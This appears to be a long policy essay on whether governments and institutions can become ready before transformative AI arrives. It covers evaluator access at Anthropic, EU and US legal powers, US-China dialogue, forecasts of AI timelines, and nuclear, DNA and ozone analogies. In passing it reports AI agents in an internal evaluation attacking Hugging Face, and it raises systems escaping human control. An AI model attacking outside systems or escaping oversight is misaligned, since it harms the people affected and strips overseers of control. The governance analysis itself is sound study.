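METR also relies on the companies for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, at Anthropic's discretion. METR takes no money from AI companies, but one co-author of the Anthropic report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must step aside. It also acknowledges that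 some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. None of this shows that the findings are wrong, and a captured evaluator would be unlikely to announce that the company hosting it was speeding up towards something dangerous. Still, the arrangement provides much weaker oversight than bank supervision does.

Other arrangements are newer or smaller. OpenAI has also agreed to admit some embedded evaluators. On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

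Public bodies can judge some dangers for themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both evaluate models. According to New York Times reporting summarized in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), the European Commission appointed a 60-member scientific panel on the most advanced models only in June 2026, and its AI safety unit has about 40 people. That unit has to cover every major developer in the world and has nobody stationed inside any of them. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, keeps resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant.

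### The authority to stop a developer

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

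This power mainly covers models on sale. The AI Act, the law behind it, largely exempts research and testing before a release in Europe, so the Hugging Face attack fell into what Parekh calls a gray zone. The exemption matters more now that companies keep more of their best systems to themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. A company could therefore build a dangerous model, use it to build the next one, and never sell either in Europe. The EU has also postponed many of its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 or later.

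The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no comparable federal power. In April two House members, one from each party, drafted a bill to require safety testing. Parekh counts it among dozens of proposals that were stalled five months later. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a way of switching AI systems off, but could not find enough support. The chairman of the House committee responsible does not expect a vote on AI legislation until 2027. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligence, but Trump opposes almost any regulation that might slow the industry.

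State laws do not fill the gap. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives no state official the power to halt a training run. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to create that power as part of the plan for slower development described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

For now, the only people who can stop an American company's training run at short notice work for that company. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is easy to defend from the company's point of view, because a careful company that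 stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But it makes the commitment weakest in a close race, when a pause would be most valuable.

Anthropic's policy still contains thresholds, including one for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. No outside body can rule on whether she is right or make Anthropic act if she is. But both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some training in 2026 without any law requiring it, so the companies are more willing to stop than their binding commitments suggest.

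### Talking to rival states

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had almost no official means of discussing AI dangers until September 2026, when they held their first AI dialogue. Days later they agreed to continue it and to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not imply a system smarter than people.

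Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides planned to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Afterwards he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which decisions it covers or how anyone would monitor compliance.

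This is quick progress by diplomatic standards, and the AI channel exists before any crisis comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nearly 14 years after the first Soviet atomic test and only after the missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between the two capitals.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. An AI incident would give both sides further reasons to stay silent. The government reporting it might have to reveal how capable its companies' models are, and the government receiving the report would have to decide whether to believe it. Exchanging test methods in calm periods could make such reports easier to believe,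 but a single autumn of talks is too little to show whether it will.

### Absorbing economic shocks

Welfare systems are the oldest part of institutional readiness, and the pandemic tested them severely. When it shut much of the American economy in March 2020, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits. It chose a flat sum partly because many states' ageing computer systems could not quickly work out a percentage of each person's former wages. Millions of people got money within weeks, but others waited months, and many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs.

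Most of those layoffs were temporary. AI might eliminate some jobs permanently, and the schemes for permanent losses are weaker. Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, which partly replaces the pay of workers on reduced hours, is designed for employers who will eventually want those workers back full time. The US programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, Trade Adjustment Assistance, stopped taking new petitions in July 2022 after Congress let its authorisation lapse. SB 53, the White House accord and the dialogue with China do not deal with lost jobs.

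Governments can act later on workforce policy than on the other tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, suggests that workforce policy can respond to effects already visible in the labour market, such as displaced workers. A late payment can still compensate an unemployed accountant in a way that it can't compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic.

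Paying for the response is harder. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, much of it from wages, so mass unemployment would shrink the government's main source of money just as more people needed help. In 2020 the government borrowed because it expected the economy to recover. If AI made the economy much richer while wages fell, there would be enough money, but governments would have to tax profits and capital to collect it.

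### When might transformative AI arrive?

Forecasts vary widely. The AI Futures Project, which has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, expects the decisive steps very soon unless someone intervenes. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

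The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large surveys of experts and people with good forecasting records, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, which implies only about a 40 per cent chance by then. In July 2026, the dates on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, were between those of the two groups.

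| Who and when | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are preferable to the best human ones without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests on a computer | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system passes harder tests, one of them involving robotics | October 2032 |
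| AI researchers surveyed in 2023, cited by Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The same AI researchers in 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Much of the spread in dates comes from the different definitions in the middle column. One of the tests for Metaculus's later date is to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. An AI system could fail that test and still be able to do the work of every programmer in California. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for two events that sound almost identical. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays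 the same.

A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 might soon develop transformative AI, though it would not itself be transformative AI. People who expect that development to take months treat 2027 as the important date, while people who expect factories, hospitals and governments to adopt AI slowly do not.

The institute's experts answered in April and May, and Metaculus's figures are from July, so neither forecast reflects METR's investigation at Anthropic. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

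### The evidence behind the November warnings

METR's report was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, under the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent.

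They then kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new figure. The median arrival date for the superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a smaller speed-up in May, and simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The February date deserves the least weight because its model gave what happened a probability of less than 4 per cent. Something in the model may therefore be wrong, and keeping only its fastest-moving futures does not fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem but assume that recent trends continue.

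The input is also uncertain, since METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be about 1.24, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also lists METR's reasons for caution: the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

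OpenAI published richer data on its own research later in November and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. Anthropic may have automated more of its work, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right while most of Anthropic's evidence is secret.

Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, then warned of "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, took the evidence seriously but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

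The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the project's model had put superintelligence at 2034 in an update published at the end of December 2025. Still, even a 20 per cent chance of having only a year left would make it reckless to plan on having ten, so people planning for institutional readiness don't need to believe 2027 is the most likely year.

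### Comparing the two speeds

One popular way to compare institutions with AI uses the length of task that AI systems can complete, which METR measures by how long the same task takes a skilled person. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Suppose a state signs a law whose audits start 18 months later. If task length doubles every four months, the wait covers

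$$\frac{18}{4} = 4.5 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 2^{4.5} \approx 23$$

If the best AI system can complete a task that takes a person an hour when the governor signs the law, its successors can complete tasks that take about 23 hours, or three working days, when the audits begin.

This looks very bad for the auditors, but the result changes greatly with small changes in the assumptions. The factor is 16 with a doubling time of 4.5 months, but about 6 with a doubling time of seven months, which is METR's long-run figure for 2019 to 2025.

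Benchmarks may also exaggerate growth in useful ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that real research tasks are messier than test tasks, and that the real tasks AI can complete are much shorter. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts implied. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and much real work can't be marked that way. However, Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

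A 23-fold increase in task length also doesn't make an AI system 23 times as dangerous. The AI Futures Project used task length in its forecasts, but even it concedes that the measure has "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows what task length would show that AI had automated programming, or whether any finite length would.

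The effect on an auditor depends on what is being audited. Checking whether a company secures its models and follows its own safety policy is about as hard after 4.5 doublings as before, but checking whether a model behaves well is much harder during a three-day task than during a one-hour one. The 18 months are still useful if the state spends them hiring auditors and the companies spend them preparing records.

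In one respect, the factor of 23 understates how slow institutions are, because it is measured only from the signing of the law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. The original draft dealt with things like facial recognition. Lawmakers adapted it during the negotiations by adding rules for general-purpose models, but the process was still slow.

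### A worked example

Asking which comes first means comparing two uncertain dates, and an example with invented numbers shows how. Divide the future into three equal periods, and suppose that transformative AI and institutional readiness arrive with these chances:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Institutions become ready | 10% | 30% | 60% |

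If the two dates are independent, AI comes first when it arrives in period 1 and readiness comes later, or when it arrives in period 2 and readiness comes in period 3:

$$0.3 \times (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.45$$

The same method gives the chance that readiness comes first:

$$0.1 \times (0.3 + 0.4) + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.19$$

In the remaining 36 per cent of cases, both arrive in the same period. So AI is more than twice as likely as readiness to come first, but the probability that it does is below 50 per cent.

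The dates for AI and readiness are unlikely to be independent. An alarming new model might frighten legislators into acting, in which case early AI would bring early readiness. Or rapid progress might intensify the race with China and lead governments to drop their rules, in which case early AI would mean late readiness. The individual chances in the table could be the same in both cases, which would differ only in which AI dates tend to go with which readiness dates.

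| How the dates pair up | AI first | Readiness first | Same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| In the same period as often as possible | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Early AI with late readiness | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Given the original numbers, the chance of AI coming first could be as low as 20 per cent or as high as 60 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast for AI and institutions and still disagree by a factor of three about how likely AI is to come first.

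If institutions become ready because AI has frightened them, the 80 per cent of ties are really narrow wins for AI, because it arrives first even when both fall in the same period. Whether the gap is harmless depends on how much damage can happen during it. A three-month wait before a government can respond to job losses is tolerable, but the same wait may not be if a system is escaping human control and no one can yet stop it. The example also favours institutions by assuming that they always become ready by the end of period 3.

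If transformative AI arrives before about 2030, evidence from the end of 2026 suggests it will more likely than not come before the United States can legally stop a dangerous training run. Congress has no vote planned before 2027, and a new regulator would then need staff, technical expertise and probably a few court cases before it could use its powers with confidence. If transformative AI arrives closer to Metaculus's date of 2032, either could come first. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about 2050, governments have more time than they took to build the system of international nuclear inspections, and it would be hard to blame a failure to prepare on the speed of AI.

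## Do institutions become ready before a technology arrives, or only afterwards?

If transformative AI arrives within a few years, a lot will depend on how quickly governments can respond once it is here. They have had to catch up with dangerous technologies before, including nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and the gases that damage the ozone layer. The rules for these three came after very different delays.

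| | Technology begins | Harm becomes visible | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | December 1938, discovery of fission | August 1945, Hiroshima | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963; Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) | 1972, first such molecule | No known disaster | American safety guidelines, 1976 |
| CFCs, gases once common in fridges and spray cans | About 1930, first sales | 1985, discovery of a hole in the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |

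### The bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission nine months before the Second World War began, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. Physicists saw the danger early. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. One of them describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to get his colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited success at best.

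Politicians had good advice too. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before anyone used it. That September, two senior American science officials warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The Soviet test surprised most of the American military planners who should have expected it.

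The most ambitious attempt to control atomic energy came in 1946, when consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with a military use. The United States would give up its bombs in stages. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version, the Baruch Plan, which would have abolished the great powers' veto in atomic matters and begun with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union proposed instead that everyone destroy their atomic weapons within three months, though only the United States then had any. The Baruch Plan failed in December, when the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

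Calmer politics would have removed only some of the obstacles to the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call its failure "overdetermined" because so many things worked against agreement. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviets. Any transfer in stages would have favoured one side at some point. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both at the start. Stalin was also determined to have his own bomb in any case.

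The changes that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have produced an agreement are drastic. They include Stalin's death in 1945, a Soviet Union content with junior status, and much less conflict between the two countries over Europe and Asia. So politics mattered, but a friendlier mood in the negotiations would probably not have been enough.

The recent war even helped the negotiators at first. Zaidi and Dafoe think governments seriously considered radical plans, such as international ownership of uranium, because the bomb was shocking and a catastrophic war had discredited ordinary politics.

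Governments also reached later agreements during periods of tension. They signed the test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, during the Vietnam War and seven weeks before Soviet tanks entered Prague. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping more countries getting the bomb. If they are right, rough equality between the rivals mattered more than good relations. But the two countries went from fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, so the world faced a large risk before the conditions for a treaty were in place.

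Peace might have made more difference before 1945. Without a world war, governments would have had less reason to spend so much so quickly on an unproven weapon. The bomb would probably have come later, and physicists would have discussed it openly for longer. Nobody can check this, but it suggests that a bad period can do harm by speeding up a technology as well as by spoiling negotiations over it.

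### DNA and the ozone layer

Biologists did much better at preparing early. In 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut, but he held off after colleagues worried that it might spread cancer. In 1974 he and other leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The American government issued guidelines the next year, several years before the first drug made with the technique, human insulin, went on sale in the 1980s.

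Several things made this easier than controlling the bomb. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American work, could withhold money from anyone who broke its rules. A delay of some months did the scientists little harm. The rules also faced no hard test, because the feared accidents did not happen and the government began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was secretly building a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Asilomar is good evidence that a profession can prepare early for accidents in its own laboratories, but not that rival states would do the same.

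CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that they could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed an international convention to cooperate on the problem, but it didn't require them to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to cuts under the Montreal Protocol.

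So institutions were partly ready before the harm became obvious. Governments could already negotiate under the convention when the ozone hole gave them a reason to hurry. The problem was also unusually manageable, since a small number of companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes. Because ozone loss built up over decades, a treaty thirteen years after the first warning could still prevent most of the damage, though the same delay would have been disastrous if the ozone layer had collapsed in a single summer.

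### What so few cases can show

A different choice of cases would give a different impression. People remember Asilomar and Montreal partly because they worked. Public health experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but the United States didn't ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Readers would be much more pessimistic about early preparation if the table included leaded petrol instead of DNA.

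Three cases are also very few. Suppose each technology of this kind has the same chance $p$ of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that three in a row cause none is $(1-p)^3$, and even if $p$ is 63 per cent that is

$$(1 - 0.63)^3 \approx 0.05$$

Three escapes could therefore have happened even if the odds of escape were very bad. The anthropic shadow makes them even weaker evidence, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it in the table.

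Zaidi and Dafoe recognise the problem and suggest treating the early nuclear period as a single observation. They recommend studying how people formed beliefs and made decisions, not just how events ended. By that standard, the three cases suggest only that institutions moved early when a few organisations could stop the dangerous activity without losing much, and late when stopping meant giving up power to a rival. AI resembles CFCs in that few companies build the most powerful systems, but the rivalry between the United States and China makes it more like nuclear weapons.

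### Readiness as a response to AI

Some people think institutions can't become ready for AI until at least early forms of it have arrived. Nobody could have written good rules for inspecting nuclear reactors in 1935, because there were no reactors. Early AI systems cause harms that voters can see, give regulators something to practise on, and may also help officials regulate.

On this view, waiting might achieve little. Suppose that readiness grows by $a$ points for every calendar year and $b$ points for every new generation of AI. After $T$ years and $G$ generations it has grown by

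$$R = aT + bG$$

Suppose a society needs 100 points to be ready, and take invented values of 1 point per year for $a$ and 15 points per AI generation for $b$. Five years and five generations give 80 points. Ten more years without new AI would add only 10, leaving the society short of 100. If $a$ were 10 and $b$ were 1, five years and five generations would give 55 points, and five more years without new AI would close the gap.

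However, $b$ is unlikely to be the same at every speed. A hospital learns a lot from using a new scanner for five years, but not if the manufacturer replaces it every month. People also have to survive the harms they learn from. Governments learned from Hiroshima what an atomic bomb does, and civilisation survived. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that governments may try to control future technologies without first seeing such a vivid example.

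Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that AI can frighten governments into acting quickly, but only weakly. Within about eleven weeks of AI agents attacking Hugging Face in July, governments and companies produced a voluntary accord and a US-China channel for reporting incidents, though both also had other causes. Congress still passed no law. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also point to the Trump administration's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model as a change from its earlier hands-off approach.

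Lessons also have to reach people who can act on them. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a review of several books on technology and power, describes a serious mismatch between power and interest among those who could govern AI. A visible accident may change nothing if a company has the power to change course but only the public has a reason to want it to.

### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

The most optimistic answer is that useful technologies spread slowly. Arvind Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on a 2025 essay he wrote with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of a method from the products built with it and from the spread of those products through society. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. For the editor to spread, thousands of companies have to buy it, retrain their staff and decide who is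 responsible for its mistakes.

Electricity is the classic example of institutions adapting only after a technology arrives. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories saw large gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced their steam engines with big electric motors but kept the old belts and shafts. The gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

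For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades. Hospitals and power companies have to test systems before relying on them, and accidents make them more cautious. They still place AI alongside electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

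Evidence from 2026 supports the view that AI is slow to affect the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which is hostile to this view, concedes that adoption is slow where safety is critical.

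Adoption inside AI companies has been much faster. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to a company figure reported by Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI said the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither figure measures useful output very well, since AI may write longer programs than people would and OpenAI's share started from a low base. But they show that working habits changed within months in the industry where that could matter most.

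The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, so no customer had to adopt them first. Slow diffusion therefore gives governments more time to deal with lost jobs than with dangerous systems inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use AI too, and that a model's capability is not the same as power over the world. That is a good reason to strengthen defences, but using AI for defence only works if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of adoption gives reason to doubt that a hospital or a water company will.

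Neither side should put too much weight on one result. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, the essay *AI as Normal Technology* gained new supporters. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* questioned how good their evidence could have been if a single product update changed their minds. The same caution applies to METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic.

### A century of change in a decade

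In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect institutions to have much less time. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. AI's growth barely affects total research effort while AI does only a small part of the research. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, the total grows at close to AI's rate.

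The change could look sudden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does 1 per cent of research and its effort grows tenfold each year, while human effort grows by 4 per cent. Total research effort rises by 13 per cent in the first year, 83 per cent in the second, and more than 400 per cent in the third. A government that planned for 13 per cent growth every year would badly underestimate the third year's growth.

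MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They imagine the past century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much more dangerous than the actual one.

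With transformative AI, technology would speed up much more than the people managing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with living through the past century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything sped up tenfold, including how fast people think and negotiate, history would take the same course. But courts would still need time for hearings, and elections would still follow the calendar. Even when it was hurrying during the pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to publish 15 days' notice of such meetings.

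One weakness of the forecast is that more research effort does not produce proportionally more progress if discoveries get harder to make. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves also expect slower gains wherever researchers need expensive experiments, as with new drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the need for real-world testing. The two sides disagree about how much progress is possible with little such testing. If AI can improve AI, mathematics and software using computers alone, institutions could face new capabilities long before factories or hospitals look any different.

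Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether progress in AI had become able to accelerate under its own power, without any growth in staff or training compute. They calculated that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model performance, to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI over a period when its models improved by 16 points, which works out as

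$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or about 9 per cent per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true number was likely lower still. On this estimate, self-sustaining acceleration had not begun. But the calculation is very rough, Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they wrote before METR published its findings on Anthropic. A large speed-up could also happen without meeting their condition, as long as companies kept adding chips and people.

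### Which problems can wait for better AI?

One objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse is that AI would speed up the solutions too. If superintelligence is aligned, people could ask it to deal with the remaining problems, and if it isn't, those problems will hardly matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They accept that it makes little sense to spend heavily today on searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

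Other problems would arrive before AI could help with them. A political leader or company executive might use AI of intermediate ability to seize power. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance, because whoever had seized power would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse put engineered weapons and AI that corrupts public debate in the same group, since both might appear before any AI that is good at countering them.

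Some problems that will arise late can be solved only early. Governments are already setting precedents on autonomous weapons and the use of outer space, and the main space treaty has changed little in almost sixty years. Treaties also take years to negotiate, officials take years to learn a subject, and voters take years to replace a president. Even if an AI adviser drafted a treaty in a minute, a legislature could still take just as long to ratify it.

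An agreement between the United States and China to share power after superintelligence has a different deadline, because once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. Before either side knows who will win, both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Similarly, almost everyone within a country might support limits on concentrated power today, but people who expect to gain that power will resist the limits more as they get closer to it.

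People can also act now to make later AI more useful to governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that British and American officials working in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. They suggest changing the rules that restrict this use, training staff early, and building AI tools that check claims, make forecasts and advise on policy. They also propose agreeing in advance on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that officials don't spend crucial months arguing about whether it has begun.

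One of their suggestions, which is relevant to the failure of 1946, is that two countries could send AI negotiators to exchange secrets, work out a deal, report only the deal, and then erase everything else from memory. That might have made nuclear inspections easier to agree on by reducing the conflict between openness and security. But each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the negotiators, and checking a foreign AI system may be harder than inspecting a uranium mine.

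It is reasonable to hope that AI will help institutions keep up with problems that come late and can be solved without political consent. That hope is weakest for the most urgent problems, because officials would need to have access to very capable AI, and trust it enough to act on its advice, before anyone used similar systems to do serious harm.

### Slow institutions slow AI down too

Institutional inertia can also delay AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues list this inertia among the dangers of a rapid acceleration, since regulators, courts and democratic procedures might lag behind. They add that fast technological change could temporarily give political elites extra power, which they could use to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. In that case AI would arrive before institutions were ready and also make them less ready.

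But local permit offices are institutions too. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 and, over three years, of projects worth $85 billion. If AI progress depends on ever more computing power, planning disputes could slow it without a new federal law on AI.

Local opposition to data centres can incidentally slow AI development, but it is a poor substitute for readiness. A town that blocks a data centre because of noise or electricity prices learns nothing about whether a model is safe, and the company may build elsewhere. The delay gives institutions some time to prepare, but they may not use it.

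### Starting early or moving faster

If institutions will always lag somewhat, they can try to start sooner or finish sooner. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, compares these options with a simulation called SIAM. It has two S-shaped curves, one for the spread of AI and one for the share of society that rules cover. Kim measures the social burden as the area between the curves while AI is ahead.

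The simulation varies the delay before the rules start to take effect and the time they take to go from 10 to 90 per cent coverage. Kim sets the delay at 1.67 years, the time from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the EU AI Act's entry into force in August 2024, and the rollout at two years. Starting a year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2 per cent, while rolling out the rules a year faster cuts it by only 30.3 per cent.

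Most of that difference follows from how Kim defines the date when the rules reach half coverage:

$$t_{\text{half}} = L + \frac{D}{2}$$

Taking a year off $L$ makes this date a year earlier, but taking a year off $D$ makes it only six months earlier. In the starting case, the rules reach the halfway point 1.67 years after AI does. The area between the curves is roughly equal to that gap, so removing a year of it should cut the burden by about 60 per cent, and removing six months by about 30 per cent. This simple arithmetic comes close to both results.

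The numbers are illustrative, as Kim says. He bases the spread of AI on the growth of training compute, which puts AI at 90 per cent of its full spread by about the middle of 2025. That is very hard to reconcile with the nine in ten executives who had noticed no effect on their firms. The simulation also assumes that saving a year at the start is no harder than saving one later. It leaves out how well the rules are enforced, since $D$ measures only how quickly coverage grows, so a government could get an excellent score by passing a useless law early.

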